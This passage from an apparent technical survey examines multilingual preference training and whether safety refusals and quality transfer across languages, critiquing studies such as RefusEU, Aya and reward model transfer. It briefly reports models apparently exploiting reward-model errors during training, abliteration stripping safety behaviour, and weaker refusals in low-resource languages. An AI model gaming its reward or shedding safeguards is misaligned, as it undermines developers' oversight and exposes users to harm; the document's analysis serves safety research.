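The five languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. For someone working on a language with no preference data at all, the most useful results are those for languages outside the training mixture:

| Training mixture and method | Lead in English | Lead in the other trained languages | Lead in untrained languages |
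|---|---|---|---|
| English only, DPO | 18.5 | – | 2.0 |
| English only, RLOO | 9.0 | – | 7.3 |
| Five languages, DPO | 22.0 | about 4 | 3.8 |
| Five languages, RLOO | 25.0 | about 13 | 19.4 |

Dang and colleagues do not give the middle column, but it follows from their averages. For RLOO on five languages it is

$$\frac{23 \times 18.6 - 18 \times 19.4 - 25.0}{4} \approx 13$$

English-only DPO improved English substantially but barely improved the other languages. RLOO's gains were much more even across languages. After training on five languages, it improved the 18 untrained languages at least as much as it improved Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. This is good evidence that general answer quality can transfer to languages without preference data. The comparison between English-only and five-language training is slightly uneven, because the first leaves 22 languages untrained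 and the second leaves 18. All 23 languages were already part of Aya 23's pretraining and fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about languages that the starting model barely knows.

Adding languages seemed to weaken DPO's performance in English. With the total fixed at 50,000 preference pairs, its English lead fell from 18.5 points to 8.0 when the mixture grew from one language to 23. Dang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that languages interfere with one another more under DPO. The evidence is weak, because each English figure comes from only 200 prompts and the margin of error on the 10.5-point drop is roughly 18 points. When the 23-language mixture included 10,000 English pairs, DPO's English lead was 26.5 points, the highest of any run. Developers who add languages should probably keep their existing English data.

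More data did not help RLOO, and the largest run got markedly worse after half a pass through its data. The 53.4% in the table comes from that run's best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, and that the extra languages and prompts gave it more errors to exploit. A simpler explanation may be that it trained for longer. Half a pass through 230,000 prompts is 115,000 prompts, whereas the other runs stopped at 100,000, after two passes through 50,000. They might also have got worse if they had continued. Either way, a developer using RLOO should save checkpoints often and compare them in every language.

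Preference training hardly changed Aya 23 8B's scores on ability tests. On a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test, the model scored 48.2% before training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On the MGSM mathematics problems, its score fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and to 35.1% with RLOO.

All these results concern general quality. Dang and colleagues tested the models on ordinary instructions and did not count harmful answers before or after training. A higher win rate on such prompts does not show whether a model became more or less willing to help with harmful requests, such as explaining how to commit a burglary.

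### The later Aya models

Cohere used preference training again in Aya Expanse, a family of 8- and 32-billion-parameter models for 23 languages, released in late 2024. According to *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, Cohere trained the 32B model on preferences offline and then online, and then merged the weights of several checkpoints. Dang and colleagues had earlier compared offline and online training as alternatives. Cohere also drew its synthetic training data from a wider range of models, which it calls "data arbitrage". Maginative's *Cohere for AI Launches Aya Expanse to Help Close the Language Gap* explains this as finding the right teacher model for each task.

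Aya Expanse's aims did include harmlessness. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya-Expanse-32B* lists safety tuning alongside multilingual preference training, and MultiLingual, a language-industry magazine, quotes Cohere as saying that preference training served both performance and safety. But the main results were again win rates against other models. *Aya Model* (2024), the report on an earlier model for 101 languages, did assess toxicity, bias and harm, but that model was trained by instruction fine-tuning. Aakanksha and colleagues studied harm and preference training together, using preference pairs built on the Aya Red-teaming prompts.

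*Minionese* (2026), a study by outside researchers, also tested the 8B version of Aya Expanse for harmful answers, using 385 harmful and 385 harmless prompts in 18 languages. Testing the finished model can show how safe it is, but not how much of that safety came from preference pairs rather than other safety tuning. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that the linguistic ability of TinyAya, a newer model with 3.35 billion parameters, was strongly skewed towards the highest-resource languages, which is a reason to test its refusals separately in the weaker ones.

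### The same question for refusals

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares training languages using preference pairs in which the chosen answer is always a refusal. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. The paper treats English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. These labels are relative, because all six low-resource languages have far more text online than most of the world's languages.

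They built the pairs in the following steps:

1. A language model received a crime category, a specific crime and a writing style, and wrote a harmful question directly in each language. (Other developers fill in fixed templates, as in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026).)
2. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, labelled the questions, and the team kept those that both called unsafe.
3. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal in the language of the question.
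4. A version of the same model without its safety behaviour wrote an answer that complied.
5. The team kept a pair if both classifiers called the refusal safe and at least one called the other answer unsafe.

This avoids the main weakness of the Aya pairs, because both answers come from almost the same model and neither is a translation. A reviewer checked 100 pairs per language in English translation. All 1,200 chosen answers were proper refusals, but the reviewer judged only 81% of the rejected answers dangerous, with 96 of 100 in Polish and 57 in German. In the remaining pairs, the model learns to prefer a refusal to an answer that may have been acceptable. The data also contain no harmless questions, so a model could reach a very low loss by refusing everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

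Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests again after abliteration had removed their safety behaviour. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and removes it. The researchers tested the models on 1,400 harmful questions per language. They defined attack success rate as the share of answers that contain harmful content, so an incoherent answer counts as safe.

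| Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated model) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only (2,889) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English (31,779) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages (34,668) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

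Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. Harmlessness transferred much better than general quality did under English-only DPO, where the lead in other languages was only two points. Abliteration may partly explain the difference. Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and DPO may have reactivated something that abliteration only partly removed. A model that never learned to refuse in Swahili might respond less well to English pairs.

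After English-only training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian questions and 13.5% of Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all twelve languages. Meta's original 70B model averaged 4.4% harmful answers in the low-resource languages, so English-only training left the model less safe there than it was before abliteration. The balanced twelve-language mixture had twelve times as many pairs as the English one, which could explain some of the difference. But the mixture of six high-resource languages had six times as many and still left a rate of 5.2%, so pairs in the low-resource languages themselves probably mattered.

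For the 8B model, by contrast, the balanced mixture gave a higher attack success rate, averaged over all twelve languages (3.5%), than English-only training (2.5%) or training without English (2.1%). Krasnodębska and colleagues report these figures in their table but write that the balanced mixture gave the lowest rate at both sizes. The project page from NASK, the Polish institute where two of them work, repeats this claim. The conclusion that English-only training is insufficient therefore rests on the 70B results.

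### Safe answers in the wrong language

The 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. Before DPO, it answered low-resource prompts in the right language 84% of the time. This rate fell to 49% after English-only training, with Slovak falling from 74% to 23%, and was 70% with the balanced mixture. (These averages are calculated from the figures for each language, because two of the paper's printed averages do not match them.) The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the prompt.

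This could explain why the smaller model looked safer after English-only training. If it answered Slovak questions in English, it could use the refusals it had just learned, while the 70B model answered in Slovak and had to transfer refusal from English. Confirming this would require a separate attack success rate for the answers in Slovak.

Training on pairs in a language did not reliably prevent the switch. After training on German pairs alone, the 8B model answered German questions in German only 17% of the time, down from 88%. French fell from 98% to 22% with the balanced mixture, which included French. The DPO loss helps to show how this can happen. The probability of a German answer $y$ is the probability of replying in German at all, times the probability of that answer among German replies:

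$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(\text{German} \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{German})$$

The probabilities of both answers in a German pair include the factor $\pi_\theta(\text{German} \mid x)$. DPO subtracts one log-probability ratio from the other, so this factor cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of the loss. A model can therefore become much less likely to reply in German without any increase in its DPO loss, which is a practical case of the unjudged third answer problem. The cancellation does not explain what causes such a shift. A developer could add an SFT term for the chosen answer to penalize the shift, and should measure the reply language at every checkpoint either way.

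### Training on one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Every run used the same number of pairs, so data size doesn't affect the comparison between languages. The table gives the attack success rate for some of the training languages, and the average is over all twelve test languages.

| Training language | Average | On English | On Polish | On Slovak | On Latvian |
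|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| French | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 12.0% | 3.4% | 8.5% | 19.6% |
| Slovak | 11.2% | 17.6% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 35.0% | 33.0% | 18.4% | 8.1% |

English was the best single source language. In seven of the other eleven languages, training on English pairs led to a lower rate than training on pairs in the language itself, though some of these differences are too small to mean much. In Latvian, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Language switching does not explain that gap, because both models answered Latvian questions in Latvian about half the time.

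Krasnodębska and colleagues report that refusals transfer better between related languages, and some of the figures support this. Training on Spanish left a rate of 1.9% in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish. But training on Lithuanian left 13.8% in Latvian, its closest relative among the twelve, which is more than twice the Latvian rate after English training. If a developer can build pairs in only one source language, English looks like a better choice than a closely related language that the model supports less well.

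None of the mixtures changed the models' knowledge much. On Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, the abliterated 8B model averaged 52.4% over eleven languages, and the four trained versions scored between 52.0% and 52.4%. The 70B model scored 73.0% before training and between 72.7% and 72.9% after. These multiple-choice scores don't measure whether the models still wrote well. Krasnodębska and colleagues rated fluency and correctness separately, but for the 8B model trained without English, the tables for the two ratings give identical scores in all six high-resource languages. This looks like a copying error, so the ratings are poor evidence for choosing between mixtures.

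### Toxic text may transfer more easily than refusals

English-only DPO has worked well across languages for a different safety task. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less, perhaps because the team updated under 2% of their parameters. For Aya 23 8B, the chance fell from 56.8% to 23.2%. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent and, in most of the larger models, less varied. When Dang and colleagues trained the same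 Aya model with English-only DPO, its general quality outside English barely improved, so how well English pairs transfer seems to depend heavily on the behavior being trained.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined mGPT and found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words in many languages. Manually reducing these neurons' activity lowered average toxicity in all 17 languages, and DPO on English pairs had also made them less active in every language. Toxic words in different languages therefore seem to have a shared source in the model, which English training can suppress. Training doesn't have to teach a replacement behaviour, since almost any other continuation counts as a success.

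Refusing a burglary question in Swahili requires more than suppressing toxic vocabulary, because the question and the directions may contain no offensive words. The model has to recognize that the Swahili prompt is harmful and then produce a refusal, which it would otherwise rarely do, preferably in Swahili. Either step can fail in a language that the model represents poorly. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which safeguards against malicious requests transferred badly. The contrast doesn't always hold, since English-only training of the 8B model in the RefusEU experiments did well on both refusals and a test of toxic text.

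Even for toxic text, transfer was weaker for languages whose representations in the model were less similar to those of English. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least in mGPT, and they also had the least pretraining text among the 17 languages. Li and colleagues could partly predict the improvement with a translation-matching test. Using 200 prompts in English and another language, they measured how often the model's internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of its English translation. Accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. A developer could run the same test on Swahili before paying for any preference pairs. A low score would be a reason not to rely on English pairs alone, but a high score would not guarantee refusals, because Li and colleagues tested the prediction only on toxicity and on languages with more resources than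 Swahili.

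## Using an English reward model to train another language

Building preference pairs in Swahili takes money and native speakers. For a developer who already has a reward model trained on English judgements, it is cheaper to have that model score answers the Swahili model writes. Wu and colleagues ran the main study of this method, called reward model transfer. They tested it on summaries and ordinary conversation, so their results concern general answer quality.

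### The procedure

With English as the source language and Spanish as the target, the method has four steps:

1. Take a base model pretrained on many languages, including English and Spanish.
2. Fine-tune one copy on Spanish prompts and answers. This copy will write the Spanish answers.
3. Fine-tune another copy on English, then train it on people's judgements of English answers. This copy is the reward model.
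4. Give the first copy Spanish prompts and let the reward model score its Spanish answers, either to pick the best of $n$ or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The reward model scores the Spanish text directly, without translation, which it can do only because its base model learned Spanish in pretraining. The reasoning is that a good English answer would still be good in Spanish, so a model that can recognize good answers in English should also recognize them in Spanish.

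The English judgements can be comparisons, as in the Bradley-Terry loss, or ratings of single answers. If $z$ is 1 for an answer that a person called good and 0 for one that the person called bad, the loss for a single rating is

$$-z\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)$$

This loss gives the scores a fixed meaning only for English answers, where $\sigma(r)$ estimates the probability that a person would call the answer good. Training does not tie the score of a Spanish answer to what Spanish readers think of it.

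### Only the order of the scores matters

Suppose the Spanish model gets the question *¿Cómo entro en casa de mi vecino para robar?* ("How do I get into my neighbour's house to steal?") and writes four answers. The scores below are invented.

| Spanish answer | Original score | Every score plus 3 | One score wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains why | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Refuses in three words | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
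| Explains how to lock one's own house | −0.4 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Gives directions for the burglary | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| **Best-of-4 returns** | The explained refusal | The explained refusal | The directions |

Adding 3 to every score doesn't change which answer the user sees, because the same answer still scores highest. In the last column only one score is wrong, but it puts the directions first, so the user gets them. Some changes of order are harmless here, such as swapping the second and third answers, because the user would still see the explained refusal.

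The constant doesn't affect reinforcement learning either, because the mean that RLOO subtracts has risen by the same 3 points. An English reward model can therefore be badly calibrated in Spanish and still be useful, as long as it ranks Spanish answers to the same question correctly.

Reward models shift their scores between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. English got the lowest scores on average, and Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were among the highest. Languages with less web text tended to get higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The models still often chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but when one cut-off score was applied to all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points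 between languages. The shift is therefore a problem for developers who filter out answers below a fixed score, but not for those who only use scores to rank answers.

The constant shift cancels only if it is the same for every answer to a prompt. When a model answers a Hindi question sometimes in Hindi and sometimes in English, the answers get different shifts, and reinforcement learning could raise the reward by changing the language instead of improving the answer. Some of the distortion also varies by item within a language. Subtracting a separate offset for each language removed 60.9% of the gap in pass rates on average, and 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores came from particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages.

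A reward model can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *RELIC* that, in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, a reward model gave −2.45 to an unsafe answer about hotwiring cars and −3.64 to the safe one. Adding a constant to all the Bodo scores would not correct this, because the order would stay the same.

### What happened in six languages

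Wu and colleagues tested summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Their base model was mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, and they trained the reward models on good-or-bad ratings of single summaries. For dialogue, they tested English, Spanish and Russian with PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and trained the reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers. Best-of-n always chose from 64 samples. Reinforcement learning (PPO) barely worked for dialogue in any language, so the dialogue results are mostly from best-of-n.

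Judges compared each trained model's answers with those from the target-language model as it was before reward optimization. Two larger language models, GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, judged all the language combinations, and native or advanced speakers judged some of the English and Spanish ones. Judges had to choose one of the two answers, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

The table gives win rates for summaries chosen by best-of-n, with PaLM-2-L as the judge. The last column is for reward models trained on English ratings machine-translated into the target language.

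| Target language | Native reward model | English reward model | Reward model trained on translated English data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 53.1% |

The English reward model beat the native one in all five languages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of different source and target languages, transfer had a win rate of 58.8%, against 57.5% for reward models trained on translated data. With English as the source, transfer averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%, so the advantage of transfer is larger than the overall average for someone who has English data. Over the other 25 combinations, transfer led by about 0.4 points, and with Russian as the source, translation did better (56.0% against 53.8%).

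The human results are less clear. Wu and colleagues report that people preferred the trained model up to more than 70% of the time, but the figure behind this, 71.4%, is for a Spanish reward model choosing English dialogue. These are the human win rates for Spanish answers:

| Task and method | English reward model | Spanish reward model | Comparisons judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 67.4% | 69.0% | 100 |
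| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% | 250 |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | 52.0% | 56.4% | 100 |

The margin of error is about 10 points with 100 comparisons and about 6 with 250. So people clearly preferred the Spanish summaries produced with the help of the English reward model, but the dialogue result is compatible with no improvement. The differences between the English and Spanish reward models are all too small to mean much. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model's win rate on Spanish dialogue was 65.0%, 13 points higher than with human judges. The claim that a foreign reward model can beat a native one therefore depends mainly on judgments by language models.

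These gains came from rather weak reward models. The English reward model classified between 62% and 71% of summaries correctly in the other five languages. Always guessing the more common label would have been right 53% to 68% of the time. A weak reward model can still produce gains when it chooses from 64 samples. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, a reward model that picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time will select a sample from the 64 that beats a random one about 70% of the time.

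In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) found similar gains with newer open models and reward models trained only on English preferences. Their nine languages included Hindi, Punjabi and Telugu, and Google's Gemini judged the answers. Five samples helped noticeably, and the gains levelled off at around 25. With 100 samples, a reward model of only 2 billion parameters improved the lead (wins minus losses) by more than 20 points for every model they tried.

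They also tried selecting answers without using preferences, by picking the one that an ordinary language model could predict best. This improved open-ended answers too, though not mathematics or programming. Some of the gain from best-of-n in other languages may therefore come from choosing more fluent text. More fluent text would help Hindi speakers, but it would not make harmful answers, such as directions for burglary, any safer.

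### Why a foreign reward model sometimes beat the native one

Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model over-fits more easily to a reward model trained in its own language. Suppose the Spanish ratings happen to favour summaries that contain certain Spanish words. A Spanish reward model learns this quirk, and a Spanish language model can score higher by using those words more often. An English reward model has quirks too, but they concern English words, which the Spanish model rarely writes. The English reward model would then be harder to exploit, even if it doesn't measure summary quality more accurately.

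This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper observes that foreign reward models beat native ones much less often when the native reward model is the judge. That would happen even without over-fitting, because native best-of-n picks whichever of the 64 answers that same judge scores highest.

Another piece of evidence comes from a bag-of-words test, which measures how well the words in a text, ignoring their order, predict a reward model's score. $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the words explain, was 0.65 when reward models scored text in their own language and 0.63 when they scored text in another. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is tiny, and the paper gives no significance test. A high $R^2$ also doesn't prove that a reward model has a quirk, since a good summary should contain the article's important words.

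The comparison with translated data is better evidence. The English reward model and the one trained on translated English ratings used the same human judgements, so better English raters can't explain the 6-point gap between them. Over-fitting could explain it, but so could bad translation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. With Russian as the source, the gap reversed, which over-fitting does not predict.

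When PaLM-2-L judged the best-of-n summaries, the English reward model beat the native one in all five target languages, but the other foreign reward models beat the native one in only 12 of 25 cases. With GPT-4 as the judge, the counts were again five of five and 11 of 25. These results count against over-fitting to native quirks as the main cause, since that should give foreign reward models in general an advantage over native ones. The advantage apparently came from the reward model being English. It had learned from 14,031 ratings, against 7,679 to 8,741 in each of the other languages, and the paper suggests that the English raters may have been better.

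When a reward model is being exploited, its score usually keeps rising during training while real quality falls, which Lambert calls reward over-optimization. Wu and colleagues looked for a related sign, a link between win rates and how far the trained models had drifted from their starting points. They found no clear link and concluded that they had not observed over-optimization, which does not fit well with their explanation. To test the explanation directly, a developer could gradually raise $n$ with a native and a foreign reward model and check whether human judgements of quality start to fall earlier with the native one.

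Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained one reward model per language, including English, from each of two 3-billion-parameter models, so every language had the same amount of data. The English reward models still chose the better answer more often in all four other languages than the reward models trained in those languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average, although they did much worse on ordinary chat in Chinese.

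Hong and colleagues then fed the same texts in five languages through each reward model and compared the internal representations with those of the base model. Training on English changed the representations least. Training on Korean changed them most and made them more similar across the five languages. They conclude that English training preserves more of what the base model had learned about other languages. But their non-English reward models were trained entirely on machine translations, so translation errors could account for the lower accuracy. Wu's native reward models don't have this problem because they were trained on original ratings in each language. For Wu's results, more and better English data seems to me the simplest explanation, and over-fitting remains unproven.

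### Choosing the source language

English was usually the best source language for best-of-n, and a source that worked well for one target language tended to work well for others. A developer can therefore try a reward model on a target language with good test data before using it on one that lacks it.

The reward models ranked differently when used for reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model produced the highest win rate in all five other languages, including 64.1% in English, compared with 61.8% for the English reward model. The Vietnamese model was trained on fewer ratings than the English one, and its accuracy on Vietnamese summaries was 71.3%, compared with 67.9% for always choosing the more common label. Neither over-fitting nor better English data predicts this result.

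Wu and colleagues tried to predict which languages would transfer well but couldn't. The ranking of source languages didn't match the amount of pretraining text, SFT data or preference data in each language. The Turkish reward model was the most accurate on its own language, but Turkish wasn't the best source. They also tested whether transfer worked better between languages that share a grammatical or phonological feature, using 123 features from a standard database of the world's languages. Only four features were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none were significant after correction for the number of tests. With six languages, the study could only have detected a strong pattern, so related languages may still help a little.

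A reward model trained on English and German together did about as well as the one trained on English alone. But in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that other languages often transferred better than English, and that Bengali was the best source for Chinese for two models.

### Without supervised data in the target language

So far, the Spanish or Turkish model has been trained on real Spanish or Turkish examples in SFT. When Wu and colleagues replaced these with machine-translated English examples, best-of-n results fell sharply. In Turkish, the win rate with the English reward model dropped from 67.2% to 47.1%, so choosing the best of 64 answers did not make up for the worse starting model.

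Poor translation was only part of the cause. When the team translated the Turkish examples into English and back again, which adds translation errors but keeps the same articles, the win rate was still 61.7%. The English examples also covered a different mix of articles, because the proportions of news and how-to articles in the summarization data varied by language. When every language used only how-to articles, translated examples did slightly better than original ones in Vietnamese and clearly better in Russian, but still worse in German, Spanish and Turkish.

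Reinforcement learning depended less on the starting model. With translated English examples, four of the five languages stayed above 50%, and Turkish reached 59.6%. German fell to 28.8%, which the paper attributes to a lack of tuning for each language pair. The difference between the methods makes sense because only reinforcement learning changes the model itself. This could matter even more for refusals. If a Swahili model refuses the burglary question once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples will contain a refusal only about 6% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would usually have no refusal to pick.

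### Letting the reward model choose training pairs

An English reward model can also be used to build preference pairs for DPO. Hong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, then trained it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In Spanish, Italian and Korean, pairs chosen by the English reward model led to better models than pairs chosen by the target-language reward model. In Chinese, the resulting models were equally good.

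Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, set out to test whether correct ranking within each language is enough. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, each wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language, including English. The reward model had learned only from English preferences, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual. For each prompt, with $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ for the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores, the pair was

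$$y_w = \arg\max_y r(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_y \big|\,r(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\,\big|$$

The chosen answer has the highest score. The rejected answer scores near the bottom but is usually not the worst, which might be gibberish and teach the model little. Adding a constant to all 64 scores shifts $\mu_x$ by the same amount and leaves the pair unchanged.

On EuroEval, a collection of 32 tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each trained alone and together with the others). Most gains were around 1 point, and no score fell by more than 1.3. SFT on the translated answers that came with the prompts did far worse, lowering scores by up to 9.9 points. For the Aya model, the paper's text reports gains from DPO in 11 of 14 settings, but its table shows only seven, none larger than 0.6 points.

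The models improved more clearly on open-ended requests. When a Qwen model judged the responses, EuroLLM-9B beat its untrained version in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the Aya model beat its own in 55.5% to 66.3%. When Magistral was the judge, EuroLLM-9B still won more than half of the comparisons in all seven languages, but the Aya model won slightly less than half in Danish and English. In separate runs, EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

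This shows that pairs chosen by an English reward model can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model ranked the Danish or French answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the ranking directly in each language, although the reward model chose the better answer about 90% of the time on a translated benchmark in several of them. They also trained EuroLLM-9B on English pairs alone. This improved scores more than training on pairs in the language itself for Danish and Spanish, but less for the other four languages. The two versions differed by 4.3 points in Italian and by at most 1.5 points in the other languages. If English pairs work nearly as well, the gain in Danish doesn't depend on good rankings of Danish answers. Training a version on randomly chosen pairs would have shown how much the ranking contributed.

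In the runs that combined all seven languages, a pair could contain a chosen answer in one language and a rejected answer in another, so the scores had to be comparable across languages as well as within each one. Mixing languages within pairs did little harm here, because the average scores of EuroLLM-9B's answers differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a spread of about 6 points within each. But all seven languages are Western European. In a mixture of English and Hindi, the shifts that Zhou and colleagues measured could determine which answer is chosen, so developers should build each pair within a single language.

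The results depended on which model wrote the answers. Most of EuroLLM-9B's gains disappeared when it was trained on pairs written by the Aya model. Online training, in which new answers are scored as the model changes, also brought no improvement in a small test in Danish. In the Aya 23 experiments, by contrast, online RLOO did much better than offline DPO. Those experiments used a different algorithm and reward model, and the Danish test covered only one language, so it is weak evidence that online training doesn't help.

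### Harmlessness and low-resource languages

The ratings in Wu and colleagues' experiments concerned the quality of summaries and the general appeal of chat answers, not harmlessness. The experiments also included no truly low-resource languages. Turkish and Vietnamese had the least text, and Wu and colleagues say the pattern may differ for lower-resource languages. The later experiments add some smaller languages, but none counted harmful answers before and after training with an English reward model.

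The method also assumes that quality means the same in every language. Wu and colleagues call this a weak assumption but accept that it fails when an answer depends on culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on questions from ten cultures and found that questions about values were the hardest. Changing a cultural fact in an answer affected the weaker reward models less than rephrasing the answer or changing its language. Such a model could easily miss the harm in the Filipino question about whether Badjao children should go to school, because the question's wording doesn't look dangerous.

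Another problem is that both answers in a pair can be safe, or both unsafe. *CroCo* shows four answers to one safety prompt. All four are refusals, and the highest-scoring one is the most helpful, since it suggests ethical alternatives. A pair made from them would teach the model to refuse more politely, but wouldn't teach it when to refuse. If all 64 answers were instructions for burglary, the highest-scoring one would become the chosen answer, and DPO would train the model to give better instructions. A developer who wants harmlessness should therefore keep only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and check that the safe one has the higher score.

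Occasional errors also matter more for harm than for summaries. Suppose half of a model's answers to the burglary question are directions, and the reward model has an independent 2% chance of scoring any one of them above every refusal. With four samples, the user gets directions about 10% of the time, mostly because all four samples are sometimes directions. With 64 samples, at least one is almost certain to be a refusal, but the user gets directions about 47% of the time, because the reward model scores around 32 sets of directions and a single error is enough. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the increase would probably be smaller. Even so, a developer shouldn't raise $n$ without knowing how often the reward model overrates harmful answers in the target language.

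## Testing whether a reward model recognises harm in the target language

A reward model can only train a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili if it scores a Swahili refusal above Swahili instructions for burglary. *The Language Barrier* used reinforcement learning to try to make a model harmless in ten languages, got poor results, and then found that its reward model ranked safe and harmful answers in the low-resource languages no better than chance. Newer reward models do much better in widely used languages, but still often fail in languages with very little text.

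### The gap in GPT-4

The paper first tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on a public set of harmful English prompts, translated with NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model. GPT-4's answers were then translated back into English for GPT-4 to classify. In nine high-resource languages, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, the harmful rate was at most 2% and the following rate at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%.

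Across the nine low-resource languages, an average of 74% of answers were relevant to the prompt, and 30% of those were harmful, although the paper's text gives 80% and 35%. Of all answers, including irrelevant ones, about 22% were harmful, 52% were refusals and 26% were irrelevant.

### Reinforcement learning in ten languages

To test whether training could close such a gap, the paper used the base version of Llama 2 7B and safety examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Kamba (a language of Kenya) and Khalkha Mongolian. NLLB translated the English data into the other nine languages.

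The model was first trained with SFT on all ten languages together. A single reward model was then trained on the translated comparisons in all ten languages, and PPO trained the SFT model to produce responses that the reward model scored higher. This differs from reward model transfer because the reward model was trained on comparisons in every language it later scored.

The table gives averages for each group of languages. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures for each language, give refusals as a share of all answers, including irrelevant ones. Llama-2-chat is Meta's own safety-trained version of the model.

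| Model | Harmful rate, high | Harmful rate, low | Following rate, high | Following rate, low | Refusals, high | Refusals, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| RLHF after SFT | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% | 11.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

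SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then raised it by 8.6 and 7.4 points, respectively. In the low-resource languages, the final model refused about as rarely as the base model. The paper reports larger improvements than these for the high-resource languages, apparently because it subtracts the high-resource rates from the low-resource base rate of 80.4%.

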